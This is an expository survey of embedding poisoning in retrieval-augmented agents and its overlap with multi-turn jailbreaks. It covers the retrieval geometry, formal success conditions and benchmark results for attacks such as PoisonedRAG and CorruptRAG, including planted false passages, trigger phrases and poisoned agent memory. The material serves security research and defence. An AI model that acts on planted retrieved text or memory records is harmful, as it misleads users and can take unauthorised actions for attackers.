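# Vector embedding poisoning in retrieval-augmented agents and its link to multi-turn jailbreaks

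## How agents retrieve by embedding, and what poisoning and multi-turn jailbreaks are

Embedding poisoning is an attack on AI systems that look things up before they answer. Such a system keeps a collection of texts, finds the ones closest in meaning to the user's question by comparing lists of numbers (embeddings), and passes them to a language model. Someone who can add text to the collection can influence what the model reads, and so what it answers or does. In a jailbreak, the attacker instead sends messages that make a model give help its safety training should lead it to refuse. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over several messages, each of which may look harmless on its own.

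Researchers have mostly studied the two attacks separately. An agent is a language model that plans, keeps records of earlier work and uses software tools. The attacks are worth studying together in agents because an agent may search a collection at every turn of a conversation and may write parts of the conversation back into the collection.

### From a question to an answer or an action

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives retrieved texts along with the question it has to answer. Facebook's AI research team introduced RAG in 2020. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into building the database, retrieving from it and generating the answer. Suppose an employee asks a company assistant whether the firm will refund a train ticket for a trip abroad.

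Before any question arrives, the operator gathers the travel policy, the staff handbook and whatever else the assistant should know, and software splits these documents into chunks. According to Mu and colleagues, large chunks can scatter the model's attention, while small ones can break up the meaning of a passage. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The chunks and their embeddings form the index.

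When the question comes in, the retriever embeds it too, measures how close it is to each stored chunk (the next section gives the formulas) and returns the k closest, where the operator sets k. Many systems first retrieve a larger set, then use a re-ranker, another model that compares the question and each chunk in more detail, to choose the final k. Many also combine embeddings with keyword search. Software then puts the chosen chunks and the question in one prompt, and the language model answers from the chunks and what it learned in training.

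The ranking measures how closely a chunk resembles the question. Unless the operator adds separate checks, a close match will rank highly regardless of who wrote it or whether it is true.

In a conversation, the latest message alone can make a poor search query, as when the employee follows up with "and in first class?" Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a user who asks why "that" crashed, where the useful record is a crash log from two sessions ago rather than the sentence most similar to the question. Many systems therefore use query rewriting, which turns the latest message and the earlier conversation into one self-contained search query. Some send several queries at once and merge the results, or add the agent's current subgoal to the search. Earlier messages therefore affect which texts the model reads later.

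An ordinary RAG system only produces an answer, while an agent may also act on it, for example by filing the refund claim. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, lists web browsers, code interpreters, databases and file systems among the tools that agents operate, and notes that tool calls can have irreversible effects. A tool's output usually goes back into the model's context without a label showing how far to trust it. Retrieved text can therefore contribute to a real action, whose result becomes more text for the model to read.

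### Memory that the agent writes

Agent memory is the set of records an agent writes during its work or conversations and retrieves in later ones, usually through the embedding retrieval just described. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a typical design in which each record pairs a past query with its solution. The system embeds the past query, ranks the records by their similarity to the new query, and adds the top few to the prompt.

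The difference lies in who writes. A company's handbook has human authors and, with luck, an editor. Du describes agent memory as a store of tool logs, observations, corrections from users, half-finished plans and the agent's own reflections on what went wrong. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) treats an agent's next action as a function of its fixed instructions, its current observation and the memory it retrieves. Du's version adds the writing step:

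$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t*, the agent receives an input *x*, reads relevant records *R* from its memory *M*, and chooses an action *a* in light of its goals *g*. The update *U* then produces the next memory state from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward signal *r*. The two equations form a loop because the agent's actions affect what it stores, which in turn affects its later actions. In Du's account, a single bad write can therefore contaminate the memory for many later steps.

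Designs differ in how they decide what to keep in memory. Some follow fixed rules, such as saving a summary after a set number of turns. Others let the language model decide, either by giving it memory functions that it can call like any other tool or by training it to manage the store. That model may have just read untrusted text, which could then end up in the store.

Summaries are also hard to verify, because they need not keep any trace of the exchanges behind them. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format three times, and the agent may then store a general preference for that format. This is sensible, but a false preference would look much the same as a true one.

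### What embedding poisoning alters

In nearly all published embedding poisoning attacks, the attacker adds text and leaves the embedding model alone. The operator's own system embeds the new text along with everything else, so the attacker doesn't tamper with the vectors directly. Mu and colleagues explain that this requires no access to the language model's weights. The text must rank among the top k results for the attacker's chosen questions and change the model's output once it is in the model's context.

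*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes 42 of 64 attack papers from May 2020 to April 2026 as placing corrupted content in the store before retrieval, and it counts agent memory as part of that store. Five other papers cover attacks that alter the query, the ranking or the retriever, and one covers an attack that works mainly through instructions in retrieved context. The remaining 16 are about extracting private data rather than steering a system's behaviour. Poisoning therefore accounts for 42 of the 48 papers on steering behaviour, though this group includes a method that plants an association while the retriever is being fine-tuned, as well as attacks on images and knowledge graphs. These counts show what researchers study and are weak evidence of what attackers do.

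An attacker needs comparatively little access to add text to a datastore. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who change the datastore directly and others who edit an outside source that the system collects automatically. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025), part of a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, includes insiders and unverified data providers among the possible sources of poisoned data. It also gives the example of a job applicant who submits a résumé containing text invisible to human readers to a system that indexes résumés for screening. The applicant needs no special access because the employer has invited the upload.

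An attacker needs write access to the database to alter a stored vector, and must influence the embedding model's training or supply, or replace the model, to corrupt it. Both are possible, but an attacker with that much control often has simpler options.

### Four attacks and the people behind them

Writers on this subject use "poisoning", "injection" and "jailbreak" loosely, sometimes for the same event. Asking who supplied the harmful input and what that person wanted helps distinguish the terms.

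| Attack | Who supplies the harmful input | How it reaches the model | What the attacker wants | The user's usual role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index poisoning | Someone who can add text to the index | The retriever ranks it highly for chosen questions | A false or slanted answer, a refusal, or a changed action | Victim |
| Indirect prompt injection | Someone who can write in a web page, email, file or tool output | The model reads it while doing a task for someone else | Obedience to the hidden instructions | Victim |
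| Single-turn jailbreak | The user | One message | Help that the model should refuse | Attacker |
| Multi-turn jailbreak | The user | Several messages, often adapted to the replies | Help that the model should refuse | Attacker |

The same document can involve both index poisoning and indirect prompt injection, as the résumé in OWASP's example does. "Poisoning" refers to how a text gets into the index and is retrieved for a question, while "injection" refers to text that gives the model instructions. A planted travel policy with a false refund limit is only poisoning, since it contains a claim and no instructions. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page with hidden instructions, that is only injection, because no index is involved.

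Standards bodies draw similar distinctions. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack and lists indirect prompt injection separately, though it notes that one technique can serve several goals. OWASP published a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications on August 4, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Prompt injection again ranked first, and vector and embedding weaknesses kept their own entry, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

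*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) models a multi-turn jailbreak as a loop with an attacker, a target model and a judge. At each turn the attacker chooses or revises a strategy, writes a message, reads the reply and adds both messages to the conversation history. The judge scores the output against the attacker's objective, and the attack succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold within a fixed number of turns. The attacker can be a person, a fixed template or another language model. Some attacks escalate gradually within one dialogue, and some keep the objective fixed and refine the approach after each refusal. Others explore several conversations in parallel, or split the objective across separate sessions and combine the answers outside those sessions.

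In ordinary index poisoning, the user is the victim. The employee asked an honest question, and somebody else planted the answer, so a defence that screens the question for bad intent would find nothing. In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker, and the people at risk are third parties whom the model's help might harm. Chu ranks the sources of instruction from developer through operator and user down to the environment, which includes retrieved text, and argues that in practice most agents treat the environment as far more trustworthy than that rank warrants.

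Poisoning and jailbreaks overlap more than the table suggests. Ammann and colleagues list an "indirect jailbreak", in which retrieved documents, rather than the user's prompt, cause the model to produce harmful output. A user might also plant a document and then ask the question that retrieves it. Such cases fall near the edge of what each literature covers. Xu and colleagues exclude jailbreaks that work through the prompt alone, and Li and colleagues consider attackers who act through the conversation interface.

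### What an attack success rate counts

Most experiments in this field report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attacker's goal is met, according to a specified judge. The judge may be a person, a search for refusal phrases or another language model. This definition doesn't specify what counts as one trial. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which each trial is one goal, such as a harmful request, and counts as a success if any of up to *K* responses passes the judge.

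More attempts then raise the rate even if the attack itself gets no better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 90 independent attempts succeeds is about 60%. Attempts within a real conversation are not independent, because the attacker adapts, so this calculation is only an illustration. But it shows why comparing a ten-turn attack with a single-message attack can mislead unless the single-message attack gets as many tries.

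A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend as much on the judge as on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into little-used languages and tested them on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. The mean success rate was 96.0% when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a larger Qwen3 model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Of 50 selected Vicuna responses, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or giving any help.

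Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates can be meaningfully compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and each rate measures its quantity well. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

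The same objection applies to any average across the attacks in this field. For a wrong factual answer, the judge checks whether the reply contains the attacker's false claim. For a harmful answer, it checks whether the model gave real help with something it should have refused. For an unauthorised tool call, the test is whether the tool ran, whatever the model wrote. If an attack produced false answers in 90% of trials and unauthorised payments in 10%, the average of 50% would describe neither risk. A refusal means that a jailbreak failed, but it counts as a success for some of the poisoning attacks that Xu and colleagues catalogue, which aim to make a system refuse legitimate questions.

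### Where poisoning and multi-turn jailbreaks may meet

An agent may read a poisoned document in the middle of a long conversation. Query rewriting lets earlier messages influence the search, so a document far from the opening question in embedding space may rank highly several turns later. Once retrieved, its text can stay in the context for the following turns. An attacker who is also the user can steer the conversation towards a document he has already planted, whereas an attacker targeting an innocent user has to prepare for wording he can't predict.

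Poison can also enter the store through a conversation. The attacker needs no access to the index, because the agent creates the record from what it has read or heard and retrieves it in a later session. Chu calls such attacks cross-session and explains that they are hard to detect because the planting looks like a normal write, the harm begins with a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. The victim may be the same user on another day or, if several users share one store, someone else.

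Finally, planted memory may make a later harmful request look legitimate. An attacker might plant a false record that the user holds a certain job, or that an earlier session approved this kind of work. Du compares an agent's memory to a belief state, a summary of past events that the agent relies on because it cannot observe the true state of the world. The agent then has little to check a false record against, unless the system also stores where each record came from. This mechanism is plausible, but evidence for memory poisoning in general does not establish it. Xu and colleagues list attacks in which planted records affect later retrieval, planning or actions, but this does not show that a record can also weaken a refusal. Testing that would require sending the same harmful request with and without the planted record.

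## Formal analysis: what a corrupted document must do to work

Formal definitions of embedding poisoning compare the operator's original index with the same index after an attacker adds texts, holding everything else fixed.

### The attacker's objective

Write $D$ for the clean index and $\Gamma$ for the texts the attacker adds, so that the poisoned index is $D \cup \Gamma$. Write $E_k(q; D \cup \Gamma)$ for the k texts that the retriever returns from it for a query $q$. The attacker has chosen a target output $t$ and looks for the added texts that achieve

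$$\max_{\Gamma}\; P\big(\text{LLM}(q,\, E_k(q; D \cup \Gamma)) \text{ adopts } t\big), \qquad |\Gamma| \le N$$

where $N$ is the number of texts the attacker can afford to add. The attacker cannot change the query, the operator's own documents, the retriever or the language model.

An early version of this objective, in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), maximises the attack success rate, which is the share of chosen questions that receive the attacker's answer. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead expresses the objective as a probability and uses a judge to decide whether an answer adopts the false claim, since a model can repeat a claim in many ways.

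The target output $t$ can be a refusal instead of a false fact. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula to define an attack that makes a system refuse legitimate questions, changing only $t$ from a wrong answer to "I don't know". The target could also be harmful advice or a tool call.

### Retrieved, then used

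Zou and colleagues split the objective into two conditions. Under the retrieval condition, the corrupted text must be among the top k texts retrieved for the target question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the target answer when the corrupted text is the only text in its context.

The first condition follows from the definition. If no added text reaches the top k, the model reads exactly what it would have read from the clean index, and the attack has changed nothing. (Keyword search is a slight exception, because it weights words by how common they are in the whole collection, and added texts can shift those counts.)

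The second condition is a working assumption. Zou and colleagues reason that a text which persuades the model alone is more likely to persuade it alongside other passages. But a text might succeed alone and fail when four other passages contradict it, or it might work only in combination with another text. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) checked this for the PoisonedRAG attack and found that a single injected passage could reproduce most of the successes. Cases that depended on combining the corrupted text with genuine evidence were rare. The assumption therefore describes that attack well, though a different attack could rely on combining texts.

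Together the two conditions give

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

This is exact if the model never produces the target output without the attacker's help. If it sometimes does, those cases need a separate term. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only questions for which the clean system did not already give the target answer.

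In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) added ten corrupted passages to an index of the seven Harry Potter books. They then put 20 questions about Potter to OpenWebUI, a chat application, running the MiniLM retriever and GPT-4o-mini. At least one corrupted passage reached the model for 13 of the questions (65%). Seven answers (35%) were hostile to Potter, compared with none before the poisoning. If all the hostile answers came from questions with a corrupted passage in the context, the second factor, the share of those questions that got a hostile answer, was 7/13, or about 54%.

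The success rate has to be conditional on retrieval. Suppose a tester gives the corrupted text directly to the model for every question, finds that it works 80% of the time, and multiplies that by a retrieval rate of 50%. The result, 40%, is correct only if the text works as often on the questions for which it is retrieved as on the others. There is little reason to expect this, because when a question has few good passages, the corrupted text ranks well more easily and the model sees less evidence against the false claim.

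### What the product leaves out

The event "retrieved" covers one corrupted text in the context and also five. If $m$ is the number of corrupted texts among the top k, a fuller version is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{m=1}^{k} P(m)\; P(\text{used} \mid m)$$

and even this ignores the order of the passages. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, show how much can change while the first factor stays put. They tested retrieval alone, on 300 queries from SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific documents, using keyword search combined with latent semantic analysis, an older embedding method. One corrupted document containing the full query reached the top ten every time. So did five. But the share of queries with at least one relevant genuine document in the top ten was 66% in the clean index, 65% with one corrupted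 document and 55% with five.

That drop is itself harmful. Even if a model ignored all five corrupted documents, it would have to answer some questions without the evidence it used to get, and each of those cases would count as a failed attack in the product.

Real systems also add stages. *Confundo* (2026) draws attention to chunking, which can separate the part of a text that resembles the question from the part that carries the claim. A re-ranker may then discard a chunk that the retriever ranked highly. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) measured the effect on attacks that try to get a document into a model's top three recommendations. Retrieval removed the attacked documents for roughly a quarter of queries, and attacks that used gradients to optimise the text against the language model succeeded less than 2% of the time end to end. Two attacks that used text written by a language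 model had success rates above 46%. One of these repeated the user's query in its output, so an edit meant to sway the generator also raised the document's rank. The factors are therefore hard to study separately, because the same text has to satisfy all of them.

For an attack on agent memory to work, the agent must first write the corrupted record. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) therefore multiplies three rates, each conditional on the previous stage.

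### Cosine similarity and dot product

The retrieval condition depends on how the system scores closeness. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which leaves only the angle between them:

$$u \cdot v = \sum_i u_i v_i, \qquad \cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

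Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example. Let the query be (0.8, 0.6). The index holds two genuine passages, A at (0.6, 0.8) and B at (0, 1), and the attacker adds a passage C at (0.9, 0.436). All four vectors have length 1 or very close to it.

| Passage | Embedding | Cosine with the query | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (corrupted) | (0.9, 0.436) | about 0.98 | 1 |
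| A (genuine) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 2 |
| B (genuine) | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 3 |

If the system returns one passage, C replaces A, and the model receives no genuine text. If it returns two, C replaces B, and the model receives both C and A.

Another corrupted passage, at (0.96, 0.28), also has length 1. Its dot product with the query is 0.768 + 0.168 = 0.936, so it would rank just behind A. Doubling its length, to (1.92, 0.56), raises the dot product to 1.872 but leaves the cosine at 0.936, because the direction is the same. The passage moves from third place to first under the dot product, and its rank under cosine similarity doesn't change.

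A passage with low cosine similarity to the query can thus still score highly if its vector is long enough, provided the dot product is positive. At a cosine of 0.1, a vector longer than 9.6 would outscore A. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that in theory a long enough vector could rank highly for any query, and they found that their attack did produce unusually long vectors on the dot-product retrievers they tried. Systems that scale every embedding to length 1 prevent this, because the dot product then equals the cosine. Attacks did better under the dot product in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who say the lack of normalisation is the likely reason.

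The attacker controls only the words, though, so whether any text has an embedding of length 9.6 depends on the operator's embedding model. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why some models allow very long vectors and others don't.

Geometry also helps explain how one text can meet both conditions. A bare copy of the question would be ideal for retrieval if the system embeds questions and passages with the same model, since its cosine with the question would be exactly 1. It would also be useless, because it makes no claim. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024) describes a property of several retrievers that eases the conflict. If the question and a second text have embeddings at nearly right angles, then the embedding of the two joined together is roughly

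$$f(q \oplus p) \approx f(q) + v, \qquad v \cdot f(q) \approx 0$$

Here $q \oplus p$ is the question followed by the second text. The dot product of the joined text with the question is then about the same as that of the question with itself, but the added text lowers the cosine similarity. If $v$ is half as long as $f(q)$, the cosine falls from 1 to about 0.89, which in the example would put the joined text below A and above B.

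This is only an approximation. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's 2024 tests on ANCE, a dot-product retriever, a passage that joined a hostile statement to copies of the query reached the top ten for just 31% of queries.

### Why a large index gives little protection

Let $s_k(q)$ be the k-th highest score among the clean texts for query $q$. A single added text enters the top k if its score exceeds $s_k(q)$. The number of texts in the index does not appear in this condition. With k = 2 in the example, C has to beat B's 0.60, and that threshold would stay the same if the operator added a million passages about unrelated subjects.

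Genuine passages close to the query make it harder for a corrupted document to be retrieved. Two more at a cosine of 0.99 would keep C from being retrieved. A larger index protects a question only to the extent that the extra documents also answer it, and for an obscure question there may be hardly any. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* makes the related point that an attacker has room to get closer to a query when the clean documents it retrieves aren't very similar to it.

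An attacker who knows the exact question can respond by moving the corrupted text's embedding even closer to the question's, and good passages may then fail to keep that text out. They can still help if k is large enough to include them, because the model then reads evidence against the false claim. Zhang and colleagues found much lower attack success after adding correct texts.

The corrupted share of the whole index is therefore a poor guide to risk. In the test by Sung and colleagues, five corrupted documents made up 0.10% of the SciFact index and half of the top ten. When the experimenters planted five documents for each of the 300 queries, the corrupted share of the index rose more than 200-fold, to 22.45%, but the average number of corrupted documents in the top ten rose only from 5.0 to 6.3.

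### What the attacker has to know

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers by whether they can see inside the models and whether they know any of the training data or stored documents. This classification suits privacy attacks, where the stored documents are the target. For poisoning, it omits what the attacker knows about the query, which matters most to the retrieval condition. Of the 13 attacks that Zhang and colleagues compare, ten assume that the attacker knows the target question, only one assumes that the attacker can read the index, and none assumes access to the language model's parameters.

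| Kind of poisoning | What the attacker knows about the queries | Where the corrupted text must rank highly | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-specific | The question, or most of its wording | One question | Users may phrase it differently |
| Topic-wide | The topic, and some sample questions | Many related questions | One text cannot be closest to them all |
| Trigger-based | A phrase that the chosen queries will contain | Queries with the phrase, and preferably no others | Somebody has to type the phrase |
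| Indiscriminate | Almost nothing | Questions on any subject | It takes many texts |

An attacker who knows only part of a query can still get corrupted documents retrieved. Sung and colleagues tested this on 162 longer SciFact queries, giving the attacker two words picked at random from each, about a fifth of its usable words. Five documents built around those words reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries, and using four words raised this to 89.5%. These tests used the same mix of keyword search and older embeddings as before. The researchers tested a modern embedding model, BGE-small, only with the full query, so word matching may explain much of the result.

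For topic-wide poisoning, the attacker has a sample of questions and wants one text to rank high for all of them. A text's average dot product with the sampled questions equals its dot product with their average embedding, so Ben-Tov and Sharif aim for that average. Suppose the users of the small index above also ask a second question, at (0, 1). A corrupted passage halfway between the two questions, at about (0.447, 0.894), has a cosine of 0.894 with each. With A and B as the only genuine passages and k = 2, the corrupted passage comes second for both questions. C comes first for the original question and last for the new one.

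With k = 1 the result reverses. The halfway passage has the better average but ranks first for neither question, while C is still first for one. Average similarity is therefore a convenient proxy for the attacker's real goal, which is to have the text retrieved for as many questions as possible. An attacker placing several texts must also decide which questions each one should cover. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best set is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently, so they instead group similar questions and write one text per group.

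The effect of trigger-based poisoning depends on the trigger. If it is a company's name, ordinary customers will type it, and the attack is close to a topic-wide one. If it is a string that nobody would write by accident, the corrupted text lies dormant until the attacker submits a query containing the string or finds a way to add it to an innocent user's query. The text should also rank poorly for all other queries so that the operator doesn't come across it, a requirement that the two conditions don't include.

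An attacker with any level of knowledge in the table may also know the retriever's parameters, which are often easy to obtain because many systems use public retrievers. With the parameters, the attacker can compute which changes of wording bring a text closer to its target. In 2024, Ben-Tov and Sharif tested attacks with this access on nine open retrievers, including E5, MiniLM and Contriever, using an index of 8.8 million web passages and varying how much the attacker knew about the queries. One passage ranked first for each of 50 known questions on all nine retrievers. When the attacker knew only the topic, ten passages reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions, on average, on six of the nine retrievers. When the attacker knew almost nothing about the questions, 100 passages reached the top ten for 5% to 20% of them on most of the retrievers.

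Defence research has concentrated on the case that is easiest to specify. Of the papers Xu and colleagues classify, 31 of the 64 on attacks are aimed at unknown future queries or records, compared with 2 of the 56 on defences.

### Where definitions stop and experiments begin

Some of these conclusions are arithmetic and hold for any model. If the model never gives the target output without the corrupted text, an attack cannot succeed more often than the retriever returns that text, so a defence that cuts its retrieval rate to 10% caps success at 10%. A high retrieval rate does not guarantee any success, because the retriever could return the corrupted text every time without the model ever giving the target output.

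Experiments are needed to show how often a model disregards such a text, and researchers who share a definition disagree on the answer. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) describes poisoning as a game between a defender and an attacker limited to a fixed amount of corruption, and it counts success much as Zou and colleagues do. But it disputes their claim that one corrupted passage can be enough, and argues that properly built systems are far more robust. The difference comes from how the system handles retrieved passages, which the definition does not specify.

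Experiments also have to show whether real text can produce the vectors that are geometrically best for the attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how well an attack would do if the attacker could insert the ideal vector directly. In the topic-wide setting, their text passages, crafted using the retriever's parameters, achieved most of that success on every retriever.

The wording of real queries is harder to predict. According to *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), every question-targeted attack whose corrupted texts have been released includes the complete target question in those texts. In one independent run of PoisonedRAG, all 500 passages contained it. Retrieval rates from such tests apply to users who ask the question exactly as the attacker wrote it. They are much weaker evidence about users who paraphrase, or about conversations in which query rewriting produces a search query that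 neither the user nor the attacker has seen.

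## Laboratory tests: corrupted documents and wrong answers

In most laboratory tests of embedding poisoning, researchers plant corrupted texts in the index of a question-answering system and count how often it gives the attacker's false answer. The published rates range from almost zero to almost 100%. Much of this variation comes from how many corrupted and correct texts the model receives together.

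### PoisonedRAG and its five texts per question

The later studies described below all compare against PoisonedRAG (2024). Zou and colleagues tested it on three public question sets, each with its own index. Natural Questions contains real Google searches and 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA has 5.2 million passages and questions that require facts from more than one passage. MS MARCO contains Bing searches and 8.8 million web passages. The researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each set, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and added five corrupted texts per question. For each question, the Contriever retriever returned five texts, and Google's PaLM 2 used them to answer.

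Each corrupted text has two parts, one for retrieval and one for generation. In the main version, the attacker can't inspect or query the retriever, so the first part repeats the target question. The second part is a passage of about 30 words, generated by GPT-4, that presents the false answer as fact.

PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, the rate was at least 88%. Giving the attacker the retriever's parameters did not raise PaLM 2's rate on any of the three datasets. The attack still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions items when the retriever searched a larger index of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

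In these tests the attacker controlled almost all of the model's context. Each question had five corrupted texts, and the context had room for five texts. On Natural Questions, corrupted texts filled 4.8 of the five places on average, leaving little that could contradict the false claim. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts instead, corrupted texts made up about a tenth of the context, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high for such a small share.

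The scoring method accounts for little of the attack's measured success. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which would include replies that mention it only to reject it. When they read the Natural Questions replies themselves, the success rate fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2.

They also asked the poisoned system 1,000 untargeted questions. The retriever returned corrupted texts for only 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An operator who checked the system with ordinary questions would probably not have noticed the poisoning.

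### When a text meets only one condition

Zou and colleagues ran simpler attacks on PaLM 2 to test whether a corrupted text must satisfy both the retrieval and generation conditions.

| What each added text contains | Natural Questions: corrupted share of the top five | Natural Questions: success | HotpotQA: corrupted share of the top five | HotpotQA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
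| A string optimised only to sway a model | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

The attacks in the first two rows clearly failed. Copies of the question filled the context but changed almost nothing. The retriever never returned the optimised strings, which came from a method that jailbreak researchers had developed.

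The third row is more worrying because the false passage had no part designed for retrieval, yet it succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions and every time on HotpotQA. Adding the copied question did not raise the success rate on HotpotQA. A passage that answers a question falsely is still about the question's subject, so its embedding is often close enough to the question's for the passage to be retrieved. An attacker may therefore need no knowledge of embeddings, and a confident false article on a thinly covered subject might be enough.

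### What happens when the index holds more correct texts

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 attacks and seven defences on a common benchmark, RAG Security Bench. Seven of the attacks aim to make the system give a chosen wrong answer, three aim to make it refuse chosen questions, and three aim to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger phrase. The benchmark uses the same three question sets as PoisonedRAG, along with SQuAD (questions crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). By default, GPT-4o-mini answered from the five texts that Contriever ranked highest and also judged the answers.

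The researchers then made two enlarged versions of each set, for a total of ten. The medium version adds five correct texts for each target question, and the large version adds 30. For Natural Questions, the large version adds 3,000 passages to an index of 2.7 million, an increase of about 0.1%.

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) present CorruptRAG, an attack designed for someone who can add only one text per question. They argue that PoisonedRAG works only when its texts outnumber the correct ones, which takes more effort and is easier to detect. A CorruptRAG text mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as out of date, and says that newer evidence supports the false one. The attacker must therefore know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand. In the AS version, the text follows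 a fixed template. In the AK version, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose so that it may also affect related questions.

The next table shows the results for Natural Questions. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average number of corrupted texts among the five that the model read.

| Attack | Original index | 5 correct texts added per question | 30 correct texts added per question |
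|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 62% (4.8) | 11% (2.4) | 3% (1.0) |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% (4.8) | 50% (2.0) | 20% (0.9) |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% (4.3) | 14% (0.4) | 0% (0.0) |
| Planted instruction to give the false answer | 94% (4.6) | 16% (1.0) | 8% (0.4) |
| Planted instruction to refuse | 85% (3.8) | 3% (0.3) | 2% (0.1) |

Success rates fell partly because correct texts pushed corrupted ones out of the top five. But PoisonedRAG still had 2.4 corrupted texts in the average context of the medium version, nearly half of what the model read, and succeeded only 11% of the time. The model mostly followed the correct texts when it had a fair number of them. CorruptRAG-AK had slightly fewer corrupted texts in the context but succeeded more than four times as often. Its advantage appears to come from what its texts say about the opposing evidence.

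The same pattern holds on the other four sets. In the medium versions of all five sets, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 11% to 35% of questions and CorruptRAG-AK for 47% to 66%. In the large versions, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 3% to 11% and CorruptRAG-AK for 12% to 44%.

These CorruptRAG figures come from attacks that used more than one text per question. On HotpotQA, both versions of CorruptRAG have a perfect retrieval score in the benchmark, which requires exactly five corrupted texts per question, so that they fill all five places and none is left over.

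GPT-4o-mini wrote the added correct texts to support the right answer, and the researchers put the exact target question at the start of each one, as PoisonedRAG does with its own texts. Few real collections hold 30 correct passages that all open with the user's question, so the large versions probably show more protection than an operator would get from ordinary good coverage. The original sets may show less protection than such coverage would give, since the clean system found only one correct text for most Natural Questions items.

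### Models, retrievers and settings

PoisonedRAG's success rate on the original Natural Questions index was 97% in the 2024 tests but 62% in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which used the original code. The corrupted texts reached the model just as often in both. The main difference was that Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the texts, and it often failed to produce a convincing false passage within the allowed number of attempts. With the answering model unchanged, the rate rose to 79% when GPT-4 wrote the passages and to 84% when GPT-4.1 did.

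The choice of answering model made less difference. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages, the attack succeeded between 81% and 84% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues estimated that one run of the attack on Natural Questions would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini as the writer, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4. A low success rate when a cheap model writes the passages is therefore weak evidence of safety.

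The ranking of attacks also changed between the two studies, so a ranking from one setup may not hold in another. In the 2024 study, a planted instruction succeeded for 62% of Natural Questions items against PaLM 2, compared with 97% for PoisonedRAG. In the benchmark, a similar attack reached 94% against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 62% for PoisonedRAG. The planted instructions had better retrieval in the benchmark, so the difference in models doesn't fully explain the change.

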